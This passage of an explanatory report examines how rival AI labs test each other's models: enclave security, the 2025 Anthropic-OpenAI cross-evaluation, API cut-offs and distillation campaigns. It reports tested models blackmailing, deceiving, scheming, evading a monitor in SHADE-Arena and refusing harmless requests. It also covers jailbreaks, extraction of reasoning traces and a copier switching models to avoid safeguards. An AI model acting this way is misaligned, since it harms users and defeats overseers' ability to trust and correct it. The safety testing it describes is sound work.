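The paper's main text gives this limit correctly, but the limit does not follow from the inequality printed just before it. That inequality uses *p*ᵏ as the probability of detection, but *p*ᵏ is the chance that every conspirator is caught, and catching one is enough to expose the theft. With *p* = 0.1, the inequality would reduce the limit from 0.11*C* for one provider to 0.003*C* for three, as if extra providers made theft easier. The paper's appendix starts from the correct condition.

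| Providers needed to read the secret | Limit if *p* = 0.1 | Limit if *p* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11*C* | 0.005*C* |
| 3 | 1.12*C* | 0.045*C* |
| 5 | 3.47*C* | 0.127*C* |

The limit depends heavily on the chance of detection, which nobody has measured. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the chance is 0.5% for one provider, that any three of five providers can read the secret, and that larger conspiracies are much easier to notice than independent detection would imply. This gives a limit of 0.138*C*. They set *C* at $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole confidential computing business and that the five providers split a $37.5 billion industry equally. The limit is then about $1 billion, or about $340 million if detection is independent.

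A frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) is probably worth more than either figure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The scenario analysis *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates $1.5 billion for 2026 and at least $18 billion by 2030. Labs also spend much of their money finding out what works. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about $500 million of it on the final training of released models.

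Cost is only a rough guide to what a thief would gain. A stolen model loses value as soon as a better one appears, but a rival that obtained it early could save months of work. Whatever the right figure, the labs would need a much larger penalty or better detection than Stephenson and colleagues assumed. If the secret is worth more than the limit, they suggest disclosing only the part that the enclave can protect. That could work for test prompts, which a lab can share in part, but not for model weights, because a model can't run with half of them missing.

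Splitting the secret among providers is also impractical for a model that has to run. Computers can calculate on encrypted shares without combining them, but very slowly. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a benchmark in which a small model with seven billion parameters took about five minutes to produce each token, a word or part of one. They put the slowdown from running a model inside an ordinary enclave at less than 7%. A lab that wanted to test a frontier model at a useful speed would have to decrypt the weights inside the enclave, so the limit for a single provider would apply. Using Stephenson and colleagues' other figures, that limit is about $38 million.

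Providers may not be independent either. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding. Several cloud companies can use the same manufacturer's chips, and a flaw in those chips could open all their enclaves at once. With *p* = 0.1, a thief who needed only that one flaw would face the limit of 0.11*C*, however many providers held a share. The estimate also assumes that a break-in leaves traces, but real attacks on enclaves do not always leave them.

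The penalty *C* comes from customers who leave and courts that award damages, so the hardware does not replace the contract as completely as the theorem suggests. Stephenson and colleagues recommend combining enclaves with clearer liability for breaches. A contract that made a provider pay $10 billion for a proven theft would raise the limit in proportion, if the provider could pay.

### From selling a secret to testing a model

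The game describes the sale of a finished invention, so it fits only part of what labs do together on safety. Two labs that develop a safety method jointly have no finished secret to put in the enclave. The game also leaves out effort, so it cannot address a partner who leaves the work to the other lab. And it ends when the buyer gets the secret, because a seller who has been paid does not care how the buyer uses it, whereas a lab that shared its test prompts with a rival would.

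*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) comes closer to what labs need. It studies games in which a player can commit to forgetting something, as software in an enclave can, and suggests using this commitment to let a partner use information only once. In one example, two generals inspect each other's weapons, negotiate and then forget what they saw, so that neither can use it in an attack. A lab could lend its prompts to a rival for a single test in the same way. Schlegel and Sun describe single-use information only in words, without working out the equilibrium, but they do calculate an example in which forgetting benefits the player who forgets. A shopkeeper who remembers what a customer paid yesterday can charge more today, so the customer buys less readily in the first place. The shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average if he remembers and 0.5 if he forgets. A lab that could prove it kept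 nothing might likewise persuade partners to share more.

The enclave can erase everything after a failed sale, but a safety test is useful only if some findings get out. The labs must agree on which ones. In the design by Trask and colleagues, both sides approve the code before it runs, and only aggregate results come out. These results reveal little about the test prompts, but they don't show the model's owner which answers were dangerous, so its engineers would not know what to fix. If the engineers see the prompts that the model failed, they learn part of the test.

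Stephenson and colleagues object to cryptographic methods that prove one fact about an invention while hiding the rest, because even a single result can be valuable to a competitor. During the Second World War, for example, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. They add that a buyer who can check only selected facts may ask the wrong questions, and might buy an elephant after confirming that it can lift as much as a forklift. A lab that receives only a safety score has the same problem, since it cannot look for dangers that the test left out.

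A written report would be more useful than a score, but an AI model that writes it inside the enclave can give away secrets in the text. Duddu and He tested this with three small models that answered questions about documents containing words marked as secret. The unprotected models repeated those words in 57% to 100% of the attacks designed to extract them. They then trained the models to resist such attacks and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked, which reduced the rate to about 1%. Subtler questions still extracted secrets from one of the models about 5% of the time. A rival that could ask thousands of questions would extract some secrets, so the labs would also have to limit the number of questions.

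## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models through their APIs

The rival labs Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested each other's models with much simpler protection than an enclave. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models through an API, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

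Each lab tested only models the other already sold, using the public API that any developer can pay to use. The only special access they gave each other was to relax some of the safety filters that run outside a model and block harmful requests or answers. With the filters on, many tests would have measured the filters instead of the model.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
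| What the tests looked for | Help with crime, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage | Disobeying higher-ranking instructions, jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's training), invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | An AI agent that holds long conversations with the model | Fixed sets of prompts and 13 simulated tasks |
| Model's private reasoning | Hidden from the tester | Visible to the tester |

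Both labs mostly used tools they already had, with few changes, and neither tried to make exact comparisons. They exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings about how each other's models work.

### What API access could reveal

Anthropic's most laborious test used an agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. The agent started from 250 short instructions, invented a setting for each and played a user. Claude Opus 4 scored the tested model's behaviour. Each average score covers about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

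GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan attacks or make drugs, and in most cases a direct request was enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 but refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios compared with less than 1%. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on what the agent happened to probe. The judge was an Anthropic model, although it rarely had information about whose answers it was scoring.

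Anthropic also placed the models in fictional scenarios in which blackmail would serve their goals. o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models.

OpenAI learned most about Claude by asking the models questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they invented few facts. But on a set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Claude's caution therefore gave users fewer answers without making the remaining answers more reliable.

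To test for scheming, OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated tasks 100 times. In one, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that the tool would give a much better result. OpenAI had developed the tasks by looking for ones that its own smaller reasoning models failed, but found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

OpenAI wrote that the faults Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on. It also valued test topics outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing, in which a model reports its operators' wrongdoing to outsiders. These topics show a competitor what Anthropic worries about, which is the kind of leak Oxley and Sampson expect from almost any alliance, but Anthropic published them anyway.

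### Little to steal

The labs kept their model weights on their own servers and did not form a joint company or take shares in each other. The risk was low even before they agreed on any safeguards, because a rival could already buy access to GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4. The exercise added only the chance to test the models with relaxed filters.

The tests were more exposed, because an ordinary API does not hide the tester's prompts from the lab that runs the model. OpenAI replayed some conversations that its human testers had written to trip up its own models, and Anthropic could in principle have recorded them. Anthropic's agent improvised its conversations from 250 instructions, so OpenAI could record the conversations but not see the instructions. An agent like this therefore protects a test better than a fixed list of prompts does.

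Anthropic also had less to keep secret than a lab with confidential tests, because it was already releasing several of its tools publicly and printed the instructions for one of its scoring systems in an appendix. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can run a narrow test without shared ownership, but much weaker evidence about projects that involve unreleased models or tests that a lab needs to keep secret.

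### Reciprocity as an exchange of hostages

Each lab was both tester and tested, which gave it a reason to behave well. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed this kind of protection in *Credible Commitments*, a 1983 article on how firms make promises believable without relying only on courts. A firm can hand its partner something that it will lose if it breaks its word, which Williamson called a hostage. In the simplest version, let *g* be what a firm gains by cheating and *h* what it loses when it forfeits the hostage. The firm keeps its promise as long as

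*g* ≤ *h*

Two firms can also exchange hostages. In one of Williamson's examples, oil companies supplied each other with petrol in different regions. Each depended on the other's deliveries, so cheating would put its own supply at risk.

A hostage works badly if the holder wants to keep it, because the holder may invent a breach to seize it. Williamson assumed that the holder values the hostage at *αh*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1, so this problem arises when *α* is close to 1. A hostage therefore works best when the giver values it highly and it is worth almost nothing to anyone else.

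In 2025 each lab held unpublished evidence of faults in the other's models. By Williamson's standard this evidence was a poor hostage, because it was useful to the lab holding it, which could use it in marketing against a competitor. The labs reduced the temptation to do so by publishing together. If one had published first, the other could have read the findings about its own models and made its own report more critical in response.

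Each lab could also cut off the other's access to its models, which was a better guarantee of cooperation. If OpenAI had closed its API to Anthropic, Anthropic would have lost something useful, while OpenAI would have gained little and lost a paying customer.

The API provided most of the protection for the labs' valuable assets. It kept each lab's weights out of the other's hands however the other behaved, so neither had to rely on a promise about them. Reciprocity mattered for things that an API cannot enforce. Each lab had to relax its filters for a competitor, knowing that the competitor would publish the worst answers it got, and had to trust the competitor to report them fairly. Neither lab seems likely to have agreed to this if only its own models had been tested.

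### What the interface ruled out

Anthropic and OpenAI nominally exchanged access, but the ordinary design of their APIs let OpenAI see more than Anthropic could. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's API hid this text from outsiders, so Anthropic had to leave out every test that relied on it. Claude's API returned the reasoning, and OpenAI quoted Claude Opus 4's at length. OpenAI found that o3 usually wrote openly about its plans to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it went on to deceive.

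Anthropic's tools could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model needed a different type of API. Some tests rely on prefill, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* lists as a limitation that OpenAI's API does not offer prefill to outside users.

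The labs' unfamiliarity with each other's models caused further problems. Anthropic passed instructions for using software tools to the OpenAI models as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. In one OpenAI test, an automatic grader marked some polite, indirect refusals as failures and did so more often for Claude. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader caused most of o3's apparent lead over Claude.

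Testers working alongside their partner's engineers would probably have avoided some of these errors, but better access would not have helped with the grader.

Stephen Casper and colleagues had made the general objection a year earlier in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that an auditor who sees only a model's answers can find individual failures but often cannot tell what causes them or how common they are. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, and can retrain the model to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and internal test results. They proposed that labs offer deeper tools through an API or on secure premises, so that auditors would not have to take the weights away.

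A later experiment supported part of this argument. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them how the model had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. The successful teams relied heavily on the data, but four teams are too few to show whether the weights or the data made the difference. A lab would be very reluctant to share either with a rival.

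A lack of deeper access does not always limit testing, however. In more recent experiments on models with planted faults, an AI auditor did best with black-box tools, although tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped. The right depth of access may therefore depend on the question. An API is enough to find out whether GPT-4.1 will help a simulated terrorist, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model is hiding something. Charnock and colleagues' middle grade of access, which exposes a few internal signals, would reveal more to safety testers but also to competitors.

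### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Before the labs published their reports, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, according to Crouse (2025) in *Claude API Controversy*. The decision became public on 1 August. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of its terms.

The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, based on a WIRED report, says that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it systematically with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and how the models handled requests about child abuse, self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing products. OpenAI replied that companies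 routinely test each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A lab that compares how two models respond to a suicidal user learns something about safety and also how to improve its own product. The API provider can record the prompts, but they do not show what the customer will do with the answers, which could include training a model on them.

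Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not clarify how the restriction would affect that work. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew the special access it had given for the joint tests, and both labs said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. The tests had ended in early July, so the dispute came too late to affect the results.

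OpenAI did not retaliate. Its spokesperson called the decision disappointing and said OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. The two reports came out together 26 days after the news. Reciprocity may have helped the labs finish the project, since each still held the other's unpublished results, but both also stood to gain good publicity from finishing it. If Anthropic's account is right, reciprocity in the joint tests did not stop OpenAI's engineers from breaking the terms elsewhere.

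### The power to switch off

A year later, OpenAI used the same power against Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years. Shah and Kalia reported that SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August 2026. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, and according to Fortune (2026) it wanted a strong coding agent to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor.

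OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, proposed shutting off Cursor's access on 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it was doing this because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI later reversed the plan, after the companies agreed on the stronger protections that Reuters reported.

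This is a strong safeguard for the owner. OpenAI did not have to prove in court that SpaceX would misuse its models, and it had nothing to retrieve because Cursor had never held the weights. An owner that has handed over a copy of the weights has no comparable remedy.

The user bears the corresponding risk of hold-up. If a supplier demands worse terms, a customer that has built its product around the supplier's model has to accept them or lose the model. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, and described the withdrawal as turning model access into a competitive tool. OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far it acted to protect itself and how far to weaken a competitor.

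A safety tester is more exposed than Cursor in one respect, because a coding tool can switch to another company's model, but a lab studying GPT-6 cannot finish the study on Claude. If the model's owner dislikes the early results, it could end access before the tester can confirm them.

Transaction-cost economics predicts that a user who fears hold-up will invest less in tools that work with only one supplier. Anthropic's 2025 tests fit that pattern, since it used its own software with light changes and accepted the resulting errors. But the exercise was short, and Anthropic's stated reason was to use its internal tools with minimal modification, so fear of a cut-off may have played no part. A lab that planned a year of work on a rival's model would have to build better tools, and would then have more to lose if its access ended.

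Contracts can limit the danger without shared ownership. Cursor, for example, had a notice period. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations would be more useful if a contract stated who decides whether a test qualifies, how long access lasts after a dispute begins, and whether the model's owner can restore its filters during a test. Reciprocal testing also helps, because a lab that cuts off its tester loses its own right to test. It helps most when each lab has about the same amount of unfinished work on the other's models.

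### No second round

The draft pact of 2026 would repeat the exercise on firmer legal terms, but accounts of its fate differ. Rai described the negotiations as continuing, while Ehsan wrote that the labs had dropped the deal. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had described several weeks of engagement with Anthropic and Google. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* also covered a separate plan, supported by both chief executives, to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. The labs do not appear to have published a second round of cross-tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the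 companies that build the models.

OpenAI found the first round of tests straightforward to run and thought shared standards and software would make later rounds easier. Anthropic found that direct coordination demanded "substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of its safety work. It preferred to release its tests openly so that other developers and outside evaluators could run them. A lab can run a published test on its own model without needing a rival's API, but it can also train the model to pass.

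## Copying a model through its own interface

During the 2025 cross-tests, APIs kept each lab from getting the other's weights, but a competitor can learn a lot from a model's answers alone. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests to train their own models on the replies. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what they took and how it noticed. None of the three was a research partner, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but a partner with API access could copy a model in the same way.

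### Query, collect, train

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, takes three steps:

1. The copier writes many prompts in the area it cares about, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores the replies.
3. It trains its own weaker model, the student, to give similar replies.

Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

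Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the word once had a narrower meaning. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every candidate answer. If the teacher gives candidate *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, training tries to reduce

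loss = −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

Suppose the teacher model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1 as the next word. A student model that sees these probabilities learns all three from one query. A student that sees only the finished text gets a single word, usually "cat", and needs many more queries to estimate the probabilities. Copying through an API mostly relies on text alone, so it needs large volumes of output.

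The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, design or training data, and the copier still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* gives Stanford's Alpaca as an early example of this kind of copying. Alpaca is a small model trained in 2023 on about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. Researchers disagree about how much ability the student gains. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such students mostly pick up the teacher's style. Human raters liked the answers, but the students improved little on tasks outside the copied material.

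Reasoning models made copying easier, because their written reasoning shows how to reach an answer. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an already capable open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. The open model's scores in competition mathematics rose sharply, though it may already have had much of the skill and needed only a little training to use it.

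Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) goes further, saying that general reasoning ability transfers, so a student model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges hardly mention them. Anthropic bases this on its own research but gives no measurements. It also says its safeguards don't transfer, which is plausible because some of them are filters that run outside the model, and a copier collects useful answers, not refusals.

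### What Anthropic found

Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies | Accounts worked in step and shared payment methods, and request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
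| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and servers pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its product plans |

The companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. No single request looked suspicious. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as any customer might. The prompt stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also exchanged information with other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms.

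Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Besides collecting answers to imitate, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a marking scheme. A lab can use such scores to train its own model. A safety tester who asks a rival's model to grade responses would collect the same kind of data.

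Anthropic responded with software that looks for copying spread across many accounts. The company also tightened its checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, which fraudsters had used most. Genuine security researchers now have to pass the stricter checks too.

The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. It gives totals for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for 151 million of these, between May and July. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, who in effect received Claude's answers, and then used those answers as training material.

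### How far to believe it

These figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also has a political interest in them, since the February post uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

Other companies have made similar claims. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). TechInformed reports that OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, and that Google reported stopping a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

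The American government sided with the labs in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some details are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they don't say so.

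China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). When Anthropic repeated its claims against Z.ai in October, the company did not immediately respond to Reuters, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported. Tom's Hardware adds that American labs have faced criticism for training on pirated books and scraped articles. That criticism weakens the labs' moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the copying happened.

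The campaigns also led rivals to cooperate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three labs were sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They needed no joint venture to do this. The hazard is low because a lab can share signs of fraud without revealing much about how it builds its models, and because each lab gains when the others recognise the same culprit. The case is therefore weak evidence about projects in which the shared knowledge is itself valuable.

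### The features that testers want

Safety researchers often ask for more than a model's finished answers, and each extra feature also helps a copier.

| Feature | Why a tester wants it | What a copier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | They show answers that the model nearly gave | More information from each query |
| Reasoning traces | They can show a plan to deceive | The most valuable training text |
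| Relaxed filters | The test then measures the model, not the filter | Answers on subjects that the filters protect |
| Fine-tuning (retraining the model on new examples) | It can bring out a hidden ability | A way to weaken the habits that make a model hard to copy |

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities from ordinary API queries to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also worked out the internal width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. That layer is a small part of the model and not enough to run it. They warned the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder, which also gave honest researchers less information.

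Anthropic has since made a similar tradeoff with reasoning traces. It now returns a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original. If OpenAI repeated its 2025 tests through the standard API, it would get only the summary. Anthropic also stops new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation before Claude's reasoning. It tells developers that it does this because copiers used such edits to make Claude print its hidden thinking. Testers sometimes edit conversations too, to see what a model would have done if an earlier message had been different.

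Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against such requests spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's top model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A partner that tests Fable's hacking skills with those safeguards relaxed would receive the answers Zhipu could not get. Relaxing safeguards is therefore riskier in a test of hacking skill than it was in the 2025 tests, which focused on how the models behaved.

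### A cap for a test and a cap for a campaign

An owner could limit the number of queries, in the hope of leaving enough for a safety test and too few for copying. The 2025 exchange gives an idea of the size of a test. In Anthropic's largest, each score covered about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. If each turn is one prompt and one reply, that makes

1,000 × 32 + 250 × 80 = 52,000 exchanges

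for each model, or 208,000 for the four OpenAI models together. The total is half that if a turn means one message from either side. Anthropic's other tests would add to it.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 test of OpenAI's models | About 208,000 | Treated as 1 | About 208,000 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (reported February 2026) | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
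| Xiaomi, March to April 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |

Alibaba's figures here come from an earlier disclosure, a letter to American lawmakers that Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, described.

A cap on exchanges per account can't separate safety tests from copying campaigns, because the safety test made by far the most exchanges per account. A cap high enough to allow its 208,000 exchanges would have let the 24,000 accounts in the February case make 5 billion, about 300 times as many as they did. To hold those accounts to 208,000 exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to allow each fewer than nine, which an ordinary customer can use up in one conversation.

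A cap on a whole organisation works much better, if the owner knows who the organisation is. A limit of 250,000 exchanges would have allowed all of Anthropic's safety test, but less than 2% of MiniMax's campaign and less than 0.2% of the exchanges Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. It would not have stopped the campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, which was smaller than the safety test.

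It is also unclear how few exchanges would be enough to copy something useful. Anthropic says it found large gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but doesn't say how many fewer. Alpaca needed about as many examples as Anthropic used to test a single model, and *s1* needed only 1,000. An owner that provides full reasoning traces could therefore lose something useful well before a tester reaches any cap high enough for a serious test.

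The subject of the test matters as much as its size. Conversations about flattery or blackmail are of little use to a company trying to train a better coding model, but tests of whether a model can hack into a network or finish a long software task produce what the copiers were looking for. A cap is therefore a reasonable safeguard for tests of behaviour but a weak one for tests of dangerous skills. Distillation helps a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, so two labs with equally good models have less to gain from each other's answers than the companies in Anthropic's reports did.

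### Anonymous customers

A customer using a false name has little reason to follow the terms of use. Even when the copier is identified, the model owner's grounds for suing are unclear. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, sorts the possible claims into copyright, breach of contract, and torts or other statutory claims. American copyright protects works of human authorship, so it does not easily fit text that a model wrote. A contract claim fits better, but the owner would have to enforce it against a company in China that may have bought its access from somebody else.

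Uren doubts that Washington can do much about this. A grey market sells American AI services to students, professors and programmers in China as well as labs, and model makers can buy the resulting conversation records. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought such records. Query caps and filters on the lab's own account cannot stop other parties from buying and selling them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's newer defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. These defences include filters that block attempts to extract reasoning, as well as bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic gave up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic by turning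 these customers away.

The estimate can't include copying that Anthropic failed to notice. A 90 percent cut, if applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would leave about 15 million, more than MiniMax took in the February case. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last. The defences also affect honest customers. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, and that some developers have had to rewrite their software.

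Anthropic has seen no copying attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Limiting a model to approved customers seems to deter copying better than any filter, but it also keeps most researchers out.

### Known partners

When a lab tests a rival's model under an agreement, the owner knows who the lab is and can set a single usage cap for it, cut it off or sue it, unlike with Alibaba's hidden accounts. None of the campaigns shows that a contract between two named labs would fail. Joint ownership would not have prevented the campaigns, since the copiers were not partners. But a lab can break the terms even when the owner knows who it is, as Musk admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's.

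The defences against copying can also spoil an honest partner's test. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, which would be fewer than 52 of the 52,000 exchanges in the test of one model. The number could be higher, because a tester who asks a model to explain its plans looks more like someone copying the model than an ordinary customer does. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. Testers can see when a request is blocked, but a tester who received altered answers would publish wrong results without knowing it.

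Anthropic has already announced hidden measures of another kind. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted its June statement that it would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, when customers used the model to develop competing ones. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A rival AI lab is among the organisations most likely to be affected. A testing agreement would have to exempt the tester's accounts from both kinds of interference, leaving the owner to rely on the cap, the contract and its logs.

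Logs are more useful for detecting copying by a partner than by a stranger, because the owner can compare a partner's logs with an agreed plan. If the plan describes 52,000 exchanges about crime and blackmail, 30,000 coding tasks would stand out. The owner would also know from the logs how much training material the partner had and on what subjects.

But these logs contain the tester's prompts, which each side would have promised not to keep under the 2026 draft pact between OpenAI and Anthropic. An owner that honoured this promise would delete its best evidence of copying. It could keep only the number of exchanges, their length and an automatic label for each subject. From these records, it could detect a large coding campaign but might miss a small one among genuine tests.

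## Testing a Gemini model without either side seeing the other's secrets

A lab that tests a rival's model through an API exposes its prompts to the rival. It could protect them by running the model on its own machines, but that requires the weights, which the owner won't hand over.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *Pₘ* be what the model's owner wants to hide and *Rₑ* what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *Pₑ* be what the evaluator wants to hide and *Rₘ* what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when

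*Pₘ* ∩ *Rₑ* ≠ ∅ and *Pₑ* ∩ *Rₘ* ≠ ∅

Each side needs at least one thing that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs the owner's weights if it insists on running the model itself, and the owner needs the evaluator's prompts if its servers are to answer them. But the servers can process a prompt without anyone at the company reading it, and an enclave relies on this.

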